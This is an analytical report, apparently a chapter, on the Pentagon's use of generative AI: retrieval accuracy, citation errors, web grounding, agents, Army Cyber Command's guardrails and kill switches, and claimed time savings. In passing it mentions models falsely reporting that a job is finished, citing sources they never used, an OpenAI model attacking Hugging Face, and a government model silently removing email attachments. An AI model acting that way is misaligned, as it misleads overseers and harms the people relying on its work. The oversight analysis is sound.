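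Mahawar and colleagues, a team of high-school students working with an Air Force officer and university researchers, used 17 questions to test how well a search found the right passage in one Air Force manual. They scored each question 1 if the right passage came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The best embedding model averaged 0.418, and reordering the results with a second model raised this to 0.528. The search covered a single manual, whereas the Department of the Air Force has more than 11,400 regulatory publications, many of which must contain similar passages.

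The same team compared its chatbot with NIPRGPT, the Air Force's earlier experiment. The chatbot was 88% as accurate as NIPRGPT on ten questions about one publication and more than two and a half times as accurate on 12 questions about another. These samples are too small to show which system is better.

Legal research has larger tests, and retrieval often does worse on them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a benchmark for finding legal passages on which the best models found only 59% of the passages they should have (their recall). Questions that need several provisions can be harder still. When Prior and colleagues moved from questions needing one provision to questions needing several, ChatGPT-5.2's average score with embedding search fell from 0.73 to 0.60, though other combinations of model and method showed no statistically significant fall.

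### Correct answers with bad evidence

A model can reach a correct conclusion without using its sources properly. Prior and colleagues tested two models on 115 questions about German laws amended after the models were trained. With a curated collection filtered by date, the models reached a fully correct conclusion in 83–87% of answers, but their legal reasoning was fully correct in only 46–51%. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model could easily reach the correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. A language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's overall, though less well on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

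A model can also produce an answer from its training and then cite a source that looks suitable, or even supports the answer, but that it didn't use. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement. Readers usually can't test that, but they can check whether the document supports the statement, and in many cases it doesn't.

*L-MARS* (2025) audited citations in answers to bar exam questions. Every retrieval method tested had about the same accuracy, so testing the answers alone would not have shown the differences in their citations. Standard RAG scored 0.131 on a strict scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both unsupported and missing citations, and 34% of its answers had no citation. A system that searched repeatedly and judged its own evidence scored 0.254, and 13% of its answers had no citation.

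A citation to a made-up document is easier to catch than a citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* found that models accept citations to the right court case but the wrong page. For the sergeant, the equivalent would be a citation with the right regulation number but a paragraph about a different vehicle.

Automatic checking helps only partly. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tested whether models could detect errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about 41% of its warnings were right. It needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. A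 checker like that could point a person to suspicious citations, but the person would still have to open the documents.

Screen design can make it easier to compare an answer with its sources. Didact, for example, shows the retrieved passages in a panel beside each answer, so users don't have to search for them.

### Does web grounding make answers reliable?

The Department of War offered no measurements to support its claim at launch that grounding Gemini in Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable" and "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucination. Prior and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they gave the same models the same questions with no retrieval, with web search and with a curated collection. The table shows the share of fully correct conclusions on the 115 questions about recently amended law.

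| Source of information | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Curated statutes, filtered by date | 83% | 83–87% |

With web search, the share of Claude answers without a fully correct conclusion fell from 76% to 37%. For ChatGPT, it fell only from 60% to 53%. Some of these answers were refusals or gave outdated rules, so the change in hallucination alone may have been different. Even with web search, neither system was reliable, because each failed to give a fully correct conclusion in more than a third of cases.

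Another part of the experiment was closer to the Pentagon's arrangement because it used Google's search grounding. DeepSeek v3.2 had no web search of its own, so Prior and colleagues gave it Google results obtained through Gemini. On 113 questions that required an older version of a law, these results raised its share of correct conclusions from 37% to 40%, while the curated collections raised it to 44–50%. Older law is a hard case for web search, which did better on recent law, and Gemini might have used the results better than DeepSeek did. Still, a three-point gain gives little support to a general promise of reliability.

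Web search does not reliably stop models from fabricating citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* cites a study of 221,000 web addresses generated by models with retrieval, which found that 3–13% were fabricated.

In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), an anonymous defence official said that Google's product appeared to draw on a store of cached web pages, and that this was on by default. Users could switch it off, but the official doubted that the average user would know to look for the setting or understand why it mattered. The official called the arrangement "catastrophic for accuracy in any context" and preferred earlier Pentagon tools, which searched collections that units had built for their own purposes. Google's representative told DefenseScoop that the platform used RAG and pointed to a document on how the company curated its index, but did not answer the outlet's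 specific questions.

The official was right to worry about the default, because users who don't know which source the model is drawing on cannot judge whether it suits the question. For a maintenance regulation, a copy of unknown age on a public website is a poor choice. But "in any context" is too broad. Public web pages are a natural source for market research or news, and both models in the table did better with web search than with training alone. Switching off web search without providing another document collection would leave the model with only its training, which gave the worst results of all.

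### Curated collections

The Army recruiters' chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, instead draws on recruiting regulations, policy documents and system references that its developers select, according to the Department of War's *AI-Powered Chatbot Helps Streamline Recruiting*. Recruiters use it for questions such as which waiver an applicant needs or how to complete a form. It had about 12,000 authorised users when the article appeared, and the Army expected up to 28,000 by November 2026.

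The article says the chatbot is "trained on authoritative recruiting resources", but the process it describes is closer to retrieval than to retraining. Developers upload reference files and remove them when they go out of date. If the model had been trained on those files, deleting one would not remove its contents from the model's parameters.

Removing old files solves the brake-inspection problem as long as someone notices that a rule has changed and deletes the right file. A team that looks after one subject and aims to update its product every two weeks can do this. Once the old files are gone, the chatbot cannot answer questions about last year's rules, though recruiters probably need those answers less often than investigators or lawyers do. A narrow collection also contains fewer similar passages, so the search is less likely to return the wrong one.

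The Army has not published an accuracy figure for the current chatbot. An earlier Sgt. Star answered potential recruits' questions on the Army's website from 2006. In Route Fifty's *'Star' power* (2007), the vendor's head of sales said its answers were correct 92% of the time. That is a vendor's claim about older technology with a different audience, so it is no guide to the current version's accuracy. MeriTalk reports that the new chatbot eases the load on senior recruiters and can reduce help-desk requests, but neither benefit shows that its answers are correct.

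A collection for the whole Pentagon is much harder to maintain. When GAMECHANGER moved to GenAI.mil, the CDAO first offered its policy search there as a beta, with full capability to follow later in the summer of 2026. Its documents are official, which makes them clearly better than the open web for policy questions. But someone still has to record when each of the tens of thousands of documents took effect and what replaced it. Curators also have to keep out documents planted by an attacker and respect limits on who may read what.

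*Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a guide from the Pentagon's standards office for engineers and other technical staff, gives more cautious advice than the launch announcement did. It says the risk of hallucination is higher when a model relies solely on public web data, and recommends using uploaded standards and the War Data Platform, the Pentagon's central store of logistics, finance and personnel data. It also tells users to check the AI's citations and search the original document by hand in case the answer has left out important context.

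But the guide overstates what RAG does when it tells users that RAG restricts the AI to answers "exclusively from the text of your uploaded documents". Retrieval adds text to the context window without removing anything the model learned in training. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models kept their own correct answer in 25–34% of cases even when the prompt told them to follow the outdated document. When the document is right and the model's training data is out of date, the same tendency would produce a wrong answer that appears to be supported by a current standard.

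The guide also suggests asking the AI to compare two versions of a standard. A search for matching passages is poorly suited to this, because the new version contains no passage to match a deleted requirement. In the tests by Huwiler and colleagues, standard RAG correctly answered only 25–35% of questions about changes between versions. An engineer would probably do better to put both complete documents in the context window, if they fit, or to run an ordinary text comparison first and ask the model to explain the differences.

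The last slide reproduces the AI prompt that Olness used to start writing the guide. It does not show how much of the finished text the model wrote, so readers cannot tell whether Olness or the model made the mistake about RAG.

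## Agentic tools: software that takes steps on its own

Instead of asking how often to inspect truck brakes, the sergeant could type "Draft work orders for every truck that is overdue for a brake inspection" and leave the steps to an agent.

### The loop

An agent receives a goal, chooses a step, makes a tool call, reads the result, and then either chooses another step or stops. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, call this a continuous loop of reasoning, action and observation. They work at the Brazilian Air Force's engineering school. With invented details, the truck job might go like this:

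1. The model searches the regulations and reads that units must inspect brakes every 30 days, or every 14 days for vehicles used in sand.
2. It queries the maintenance database for the unit's 40 trucks. Six inspections are more than 30 days old, and two trucks have no inspection date.
3. It looks up where the trucks have been working and finds five more that are overdue under the 14-day rule.
4. It drafts 11 work orders, lists the two trucks without dates for the sergeant to check, and stops.

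The sergeant never mentioned sand. The model chose the third step because of what it read in the first. An ordinary program would check for sand only if its programmer had thought to include that check.

A language model can only write text, so other software must carry out each tool call. The model writes a request in a set format, naming a tool and giving the details that tool needs. A surrounding program, often called the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the context window. The model then generates its next request from the longer text. This loop ends when the model writes a final answer, when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, or when a person intervenes. A model can also stop too early and report that it has finished, because it generates that report in the same way as any other text.

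The context window is the agent's working memory. In a long job the results of earlier steps may fill it, and the harness must then drop or summarise some of them. If the summary leaves out the rule about sand, the model may draft the remaining work orders without applying it. Some harnesses also let the agent save notes to a file and read them in a later session. This can reduce repeated work, but a wrong note can cause mistakes for weeks.

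Permissions determine which tool calls succeed. Telling an agent "do not change any records" only adds text to the context window, which the model may not follow. If the agent's account lacks permission to change records, the database will reject the request whatever the model writes. Braga and colleagues propose different permissions for different kinds of work, under which an agent could have wide access to data but very little freedom to act. Their administrative agents could query and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely, but could only produce reports and analyses. Tactical agents might see live sensor data, but could only issue alerts and suggestions.

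A job can also be divided among several agents. In the Brazilian proposal, a design with no prototype, a coordinating agent splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each with its own limited set of tools and data. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Splitting the work gives each agent a shorter context and narrower permissions, but information can get lost between agents. If the agent that reads the regulation reports only "every 30 days" and omits the part about sand, the coordinating agent has no indication that it should check for sand.

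### Three products called agents

Companies and officials use the word "agent" for products that work very differently. The best way to tell them apart is by who or what chooses the next step.

The simplest tool is a saved set of instructions. An officer writes "Turn my notes into an award submission in this format" once, saves it, and reuses it for the next award. The officer still supplies the notes, reads the draft and sends it. The custom GPTs in ChatGPT Mil can work this way, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms.

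In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides the order of steps in advance, and a language model performs one or more of them. For example, software might collect the inspection records every morning, have a model summarise them, and email the summary to the sergeant. Army Cyber Command's NimbusAI may be a military example. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army account, calls it an "intelligent workflow engine" for the platform that holds the Army's network-defence data. Operators query that data in ordinary language through a companion chat tool, GuardianGPT. Garrett does not explain how NimbusAI's steps are ordered, so the label is the main reason to call it a workflow.

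In a true agent, the model chooses the steps, as it did in the truck job.

| Product | Who chooses the next step | What it does about the trucks | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions | The user | Drafts a work order from details the user pastes in | A bad draft, which the user may catch |
| Fixed workflow | A programmer, in advance | Compares every inspection date with the 30-day limit | The same mistake for every truck used in sand |
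| Agent | The model, during the job | Finds the rule, checks where the trucks have been and drafts the orders | An unexpected step, or stopping too early |

A fixed workflow is usually better than an agent when the steps are known and rarely change, because testers can try every path through it and it makes fewer calls to an expensive model. An agent is more useful when the right next step depends on the result of the last one.

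### Agent Designer and the 100,000 agents

*Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) introduced Agent Designer as a way for GenAI.mil users to automate "repetitive, multi-step administrative tasks" without programming. Kelly, Google's vice president for federal business, gives as examples drafting award submissions, action items from team calls and read-aheads (papers for people to read before a meeting), and breaking a large goal into a checklist. Saved instructions are enough for all of these, and people still carry out the tasks on the checklist. Many of the tools built with Agent Designer are therefore probably saved instructions, though some may search files or follow several steps.

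The best-known count of agents comes from Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, he said on 23 April 2026, "Here we are two weeks later, we have 100,000 agents". Agent Designer had been open for more than six weeks by then, but Glassman may have been counting the two weeks from the CDAO's release of agents, which he had just mentioned.

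The figure counts the agents people had built. An agent that someone tried once in March counts as much as one that a whole office uses every day, and if ten offices each built an award writer, all ten are counted. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, says users created more than 40,000 in the first week. If so, at least 40% of Glassman's total was built while people were trying out a new feature.

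Later counts of agents are hard to reconcile. Edwards reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, still gave the figure as "more than 100,000" at the end of June. According to Defense One's page, staff have "deployed" more than half a million since launch. People may have built many more over the summer, or the two figures may count different things. A better measure of how much the Pentagon relies on agents would be the number that made tool calls in the past month, and how many of those could change a record or send a message.

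### Why long tasks fail

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, a task has n steps, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result. If errors at different steps are independent, then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy per step, it will complete the task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An agent that looks almost perfect in a short demonstration can therefore fail most of its longer jobs.

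Repairing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent, a program or a person catches and repairs four out of five errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the success rate rises from 36% to 82%.

The timing of checks also matters. Suppose a reviewer catches every error but looks only at the finished job, and the agent starts again after each failure. The agent will need about 2.8 attempts on average (1/0.36), or 56 steps. If the reviewer checks after every five steps and the agent repeats only the failed block, the average falls to about 26 steps. This works only if the agent can undo or repeat the steps, as it can when rewriting a draft but not after emailing another headquarters.

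The assumption of independent errors is often wrong. If an agent never errs on half its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but it completes (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2 = 56% of 20-step tasks instead of the 36% expected with independent errors. A unit that could identify the tasks the agent completes without error would do better still by giving it only those.

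Other effects make long tasks harder than the formula suggests. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents did acceptably on short tasks but much worse on long ones, because they planned badly, lost track of earlier information or built on earlier errors. Step accuracy measured in a short test may therefore overstate accuracy in the later steps of a long task. Braga and colleagues sensibly propose reporting an agent's reliability by task length.

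### How long a task can agents complete?

To measure reliability, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

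METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can no longer show how far the best models have advanced.

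Few offices would accept a tool that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is a better guide for them. It can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

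These two numbers also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. If a model made independent errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5). For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. If METR's fitted curve holds at higher reliability levels, Opus 4.5 would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

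METR's results may not carry over to staff work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually score the result. An agent writing code can also run it, read the error message and try again, the kind of repair that turned 36% into 82%. An agent that uses the wrong definition of readiness in a staff paper gets no error message to correct it. Staff tasks also depend on things nobody has written down, such as what the commander meant by a request. METR's timed participants were usually new to the project, so an officer who knows the unit might finish a comparable task much sooner.

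The results also don't automatically apply to the models on government networks. METR tested particular models with its own harness, while GenAI.mil offers approved versions with whatever tools and limits the Pentagon allows. For instance, ChatGPT Mil launched with a limited set of features, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to add more over time. A model that can complete a 12-hour programming task with full access to a computer can't do it from a chat page where it can only read files. The Pentagon would have to test the versions its staff use on the tasks it wants to give the models.

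### Army Cyber Command's agents

Network defence is closer to METR's tasks than most staff work is, and Army Cyber Command is trying to use agents for much of it. The command operates and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, to build agents. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed the group in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

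Each agent has the same work role as a human specialist, such as a host analyst, who looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers. Eubank said the task force had taken about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked human workflows. He also listed an agentic red team, which plays the attacker to test defences, and 17 "agentic mission elements". These and other mission elements search the Pentagon's network every day.

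Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. We can therefore infer little about these agents from METR's newest results, even on similar tasks.

In *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, Eubank describes how the command trains an agent. The agent gets a work role and a job qualification record, then goes on a mission "with a human watching". When it makes a mistake, people show it the right way, and it "retrains itself". He could mean that staff correct the agent's instructions and examples, or that they retrain the model's parameters. Staff can read a corrected instruction to see what changed. Retraining the parameters can change how the agent does tasks it used to get right, so the team would need to repeat its earlier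 tests.

By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human teams of this kind defend networks and hunt for intruders. The mapping is a plan for the team's roles and does not show that agents can already replace a human team. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that the agents first operate in a sandbox, a test environment separate from live systems, and that the command then lets them work in the Army's part of the network "over time".

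Eubank told the same October conference that all of the work was "safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk, and that each machine team "checks in with the human team daily". Strictly speaking, a human in the loop approves an action before it takes effect, whereas a daily check might review actions the agent has already taken. In August, Eubank had described people as "in and on the loop", so the command may use both prior approval and later review.

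The faster an agent works, the more it does between human checks. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports Eubank's claim that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so a person who checked such an agent once a day would have about 60 days' worth of human work to review each time. Eubank did not name the task or compare the quality of the results. Having a person review all the output properly could take up much of the time saved.

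### Loosening the limits

The command wants to give agents more freedom as they improve, which Eubank described as working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". People watch an agent do routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether it may do a task unsupervised.

The approach is reasonable, and many organisations treat new staff the same way, but it depends on how much evidence the board requires. Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", without saying how many tasks they had completed. Suppose they had completed 300. If an agent strays with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A clean record of 300 tasks would be reasonable evidence that the agent strays less than once in 100 tasks, but not that it strays less than once in 10,000. Supporting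 the second claim would take about 30,000 clean tasks.

An agent can build up a record of that length quickly in a sandbox. The record is useful only if the sandbox resembles the real network and the people watching would notice the agent straying. A record on one task is also weak evidence of how the agent will do on another, so the board has good reason to decide task by task.

In contrast, Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the agent in another of the command's projects, an offensive tool, "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to the project page.

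### Project Griffin

Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, is meant to respond to threats detected on the Army's networks. It grew out of an exercise in which technology companies discussed how the Army could respond to thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* that its agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously".

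The planned system would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond through existing security software such as Microsoft Defender. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes seven permitted functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The system would be a fixed workflow if it applied a firewall block whenever a model's score passed a threshold, but an agent if it chose what to examine when investigating an alert and then picked a response from the permitted actions. Having only a few permitted actions makes testing easier, but a wrong firewall block can still cut off a unit that needs its connection.

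False alarms are a serious problem for such a system. The Army's existing monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to Pugh in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Suppose that means it flags 90% of attacks, that ten of every 10,000 events are attacks, and that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. For every 10,000 events, it would catch nine attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in 12 would point to a real attack. An analyst can dismiss the false alarms, but an agent that acted on every flag would disrupt legitimate work about 11 times for every attack it stopped.

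In its solicitation, the Army therefore asks for adjustable confidence thresholds that limit how strongly the system may respond. Administrators could, for example, allow a brief block at moderate confidence but require much higher confidence before the software patches a server. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate. If the system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a 95% threshold will let through far more mistakes than administrators expect.

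The solicitation also requires a complete audit trail, an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds. Undoing a firewall block restores the connection but not the messages a unit missed while it was blocked. A very fast agent may also finish a harmful action before anyone presses the kill switch.

The agents themselves could become targets. Wayne Sok, an Army product manager for defensive cyber systems, warned companies that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would leave the Army more exposed. He also called it a "reality check" that an OpenAI model had attacked another company, Hugging Face.

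The Army received more than 100 submissions, narrowed them to ten companies and chose two. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, names them as Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business) and World Wide Technology (a technology services company). Pugh had expected to announce the awards on 16 October, but MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* dates the announcement to 26 October. The pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. By comparison, the Pentagon's contracts with the model developers are worth up to $200 million each. The Army is still deciding which responses it will let the agents make, beginning with its own part of the network.

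## Why officials want these tools in daily work

Army Cyber Command wants agents partly because it expects attacks too fast for people to stop. Officials also want staff to use language models for travel forms and award packages, where that reason doesn't apply. Lopez reports that on the day GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth told everyone in the department to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". He added that AI "should be your teammate".

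A month later Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It orders the department to become "AI-first" and lists seven "pace-setting projects". Five concern fighting and intelligence. The other two are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, a project meant to work out how to build agents for office work quickly and securely.

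Officials rarely give their whole argument at once. Pieced together from the strategy, speeches and interviews, it has five premises:

1. Staff work takes time that the mission needs.
2. The tools cut that time without making the work worse.
3. The time saved goes to the mission.
4. Rivals will gain if the United States adopts the tools slowly.
5. The risks are manageable.

The tools can free time for the mission only if they save time. The worry about rivals depends less on time savings, since a military might adopt a tool that saves no time today in order to learn how to use a better one.

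### Paperwork, staff cuts and a war

The most specific estimate of the paperwork burden comes from Jonathan Hudgins, a Google manager and Air Force Reserve lieutenant colonel. In AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article sponsored by Google, he says that administrative tasks take "two to three hours" of a service member's eight- or 12-hour day, or perhaps more. This is one officer's impression, and his employer sells AI tools meant to reduce that work. The evidence is firmer that reports to Congress have multiplied. Congress required about 500 from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

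Before software can run on a military network, it needs an authority to operate, a formal approval that requires long security documents. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing agents on parts of this process, and that Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, thinks generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks now done by people typing "massive pages of documents every time". Some of that typing is surely unnecessary, but an engineer who writes a security plan also has to examine the system, and may skip that examination if a model writes the plan.

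Glassman, the research and engineering official, gave a more urgent reason in April 2026. He said the department had lost "some really, really good people" to the Deferred Resignation Program, which paid federal employees for a period if they agreed to leave, and that the war with Iran was adding work almost every day. One short-handed team had to write a report for Congress. Glassman told it to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", and about a week later the team told him the result was its best report in five years. DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the report.

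The team was judging its own work, so the story is poor evidence of quality. But the team had too few people to spend the usual hours on careful work. Without AI, it might have sent Congress a late or thin report, and a checked AI draft could well be better than either.

### The claimed savings

The most quoted figure comes from Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. At the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in June 2026, he imitated an employee who loads papers into the tool and has it draft, in five hours, a congressional report "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". The passage, which DefenseScoop quotes in full, reads more like an illustration than a measurement. Michael named no report, and the five hours cover only a draft.

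Captains Ryan Hetrick and Anthony McHugh lead the GenAI.mil Task Force, which builds tools alongside military units and trains enthusiasts in those units to spread the results. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the task force has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg. According to MeriTalk, it also built a cyber agent with the 101st Airborne Division in a tent at Fort Campbell. For the White House's World Cup task force, it built an agent that helps write spot reports, which are short messages about something that has just happened.

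| Task | Claimed change | Who claims it | What is missing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress | 200 hours to 5 (−97.5%) | Michael | A named report; time for checking the draft | DefenseScoop |
| Cyber workflow | 100 hours to 15 (−85%) | Hetrick | What the task was; how anyone timed it | MeriTalk |
| Spot report | About 20 minutes to 90 seconds (−92.5%) | Hetrick | Accuracy before and after | MeriTalk |
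| Workflows at Fort Bragg | Days to minutes | Pentagon research office | Which workflows; any hours worked | Collins |
| "Many tasks" | Months to days | Chief Digital and AI Office | Which tasks; any hours worked | Department of War |
| Policy research with GAMECHANGER | Months to hours, "often" | Chief Digital and AI Office | How often; whether the research was as complete | Department of War |

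All six claims come from people who run or promote the tools, and none came with a documented baseline, a comparison of quality or an outside check. The claims also measure time in different ways. "Months to days" probably refers to calendar time. A report that needs only 200 hours of work can take three months because of weeks spent waiting for data and signatures, which faster drafting doesn't shorten.

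Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for every gain, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He is right about the department as a whole, but a single task is much easier to measure. The Pentagon could have some teams write a type of report with the tool and others without it, time all the work, and ask reviewers to grade the reports without knowing which ones were written with the tool.

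In the January strategy, Hegseth told the CDAO to create measures of both "usage and mission impact", and said that future funding would depend mainly on them. Usage is far easier to measure than impact, so a manager who wants to keep a project has a reason to increase log-ins. In June, Constantin reported that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy measures or internal assessment of the platform's output. At launch, Purtilo, an outside expert, had said in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon’s New Gemini-Powered AI Tool Rolls Out of the Gate* (2025) that failing to study the effects in detail would be a missed opportunity.

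### Subtracting the checking

A fair figure for time saved has to count everything a person does after the model has produced a draft:

net time saved = old time − (drafting time + checking time + correction time)

Suppose someone needs 60 hours to check Michael's five-hour report against its sources and finds nothing to correct. The saving falls from 195 hours to 200 − (5 + 60) = 135 hours, which is still about two thirds of the original 200. Checking and correction would have to take 195 hours before the tool saved nothing, so Michael could have greatly overestimated the saving and still be right that the tool saves time.

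The spot report leaves less time for checking. Cutting the task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds saves 18.5 minutes, but a five-minute call to confirm the location and the number of people hurt reduces the saving to 13.5 minutes. If the old 20 minutes included such a call and the new 90 seconds do not, part of the claimed saving comes from skipping a check.

Building the tool also takes time. If four people had worked on the Fort Campbell agent for two 40-hour weeks, that would be 320 hours. At 85 hours saved per use, the agent would have saved more time than it took to build by its fourth use. Building it would be an excellent use of time for a weekly task but a poor one for something the division does once a year.

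The formula also leaves out time that other people lose. Joe Kochan, who runs an association of companies and other organisations working on wireless technology for the Pentagon, spoke at the same event as Michael. He said that a language model a government office had installed to meet cybersecurity requirements was removing attachments from emails to him without the senders noticing. The anecdote, in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), concerns a different tool, but an office that timed only its own work would miss the hours Kochan spends chasing documents.

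The congressional reports are a small part of the Pentagon's work. Even if the tools saved the full 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports a year, they would free 273,000 hours, the working time of about 137 people. If each report then needed 60 hours of checking, the saving would fall to about 95 people's time. A department of three million would gain more from saving each regular user a few minutes a day.

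### What productivity studies have found

Studies of ordinary work report much smaller savings than the Pentagon's examples. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, or about 13% less time per problem. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, so the claim "without loss of quality" may not hold for experts.

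The British civil service is a closer comparison to Pentagon office work. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants took part in a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, the UK government reported in 2025. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings were improving productivity, although measuring productivity was not its main aim. Users there summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but did worse on a spreadsheet task.

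People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon tests, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, and METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a real speed-up, though METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI. The original trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people how much time they saved.

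The effects are smaller still across whole jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, with no detectable effect on their earnings or recorded hours. Rogelberg cites Goldman Sachs analysts who found that AI saved some workers up to an hour a day but raised overall productivity little or not at all, because too few companies had adopted it.

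These results don't refute Hetrick or Michael. If a task takes up 5% of someone's year and an agent cuts it by 85%, that saves about 4% of the year, close to the Danish figure. Applying the 85% to the whole job would be a mistake. Small savings can still add up. If each of the Pentagon's half million near-daily users really saved 26 minutes of an eight-hour day, the total would equal the working time of about 27,000 people.

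Under Hegseth's strategy, becoming AI-first means redesigning procedures as if today's AI had existed when people first wrote them. Most of these studies measured tools added to existing procedures, which may explain their modest results. Redesign might produce larger gains, but it could also remove steps that catch mistakes, so the Pentagon would need to measure quality as well as time.

### Where the saved time goes

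Glassman said the tools free service members for training and other important tasks. AFCEA's article suggests that every hour saved could go to assessing an adversary, preparing a sortie or "turning wrenches". Neither gives figures for what people did with the time.

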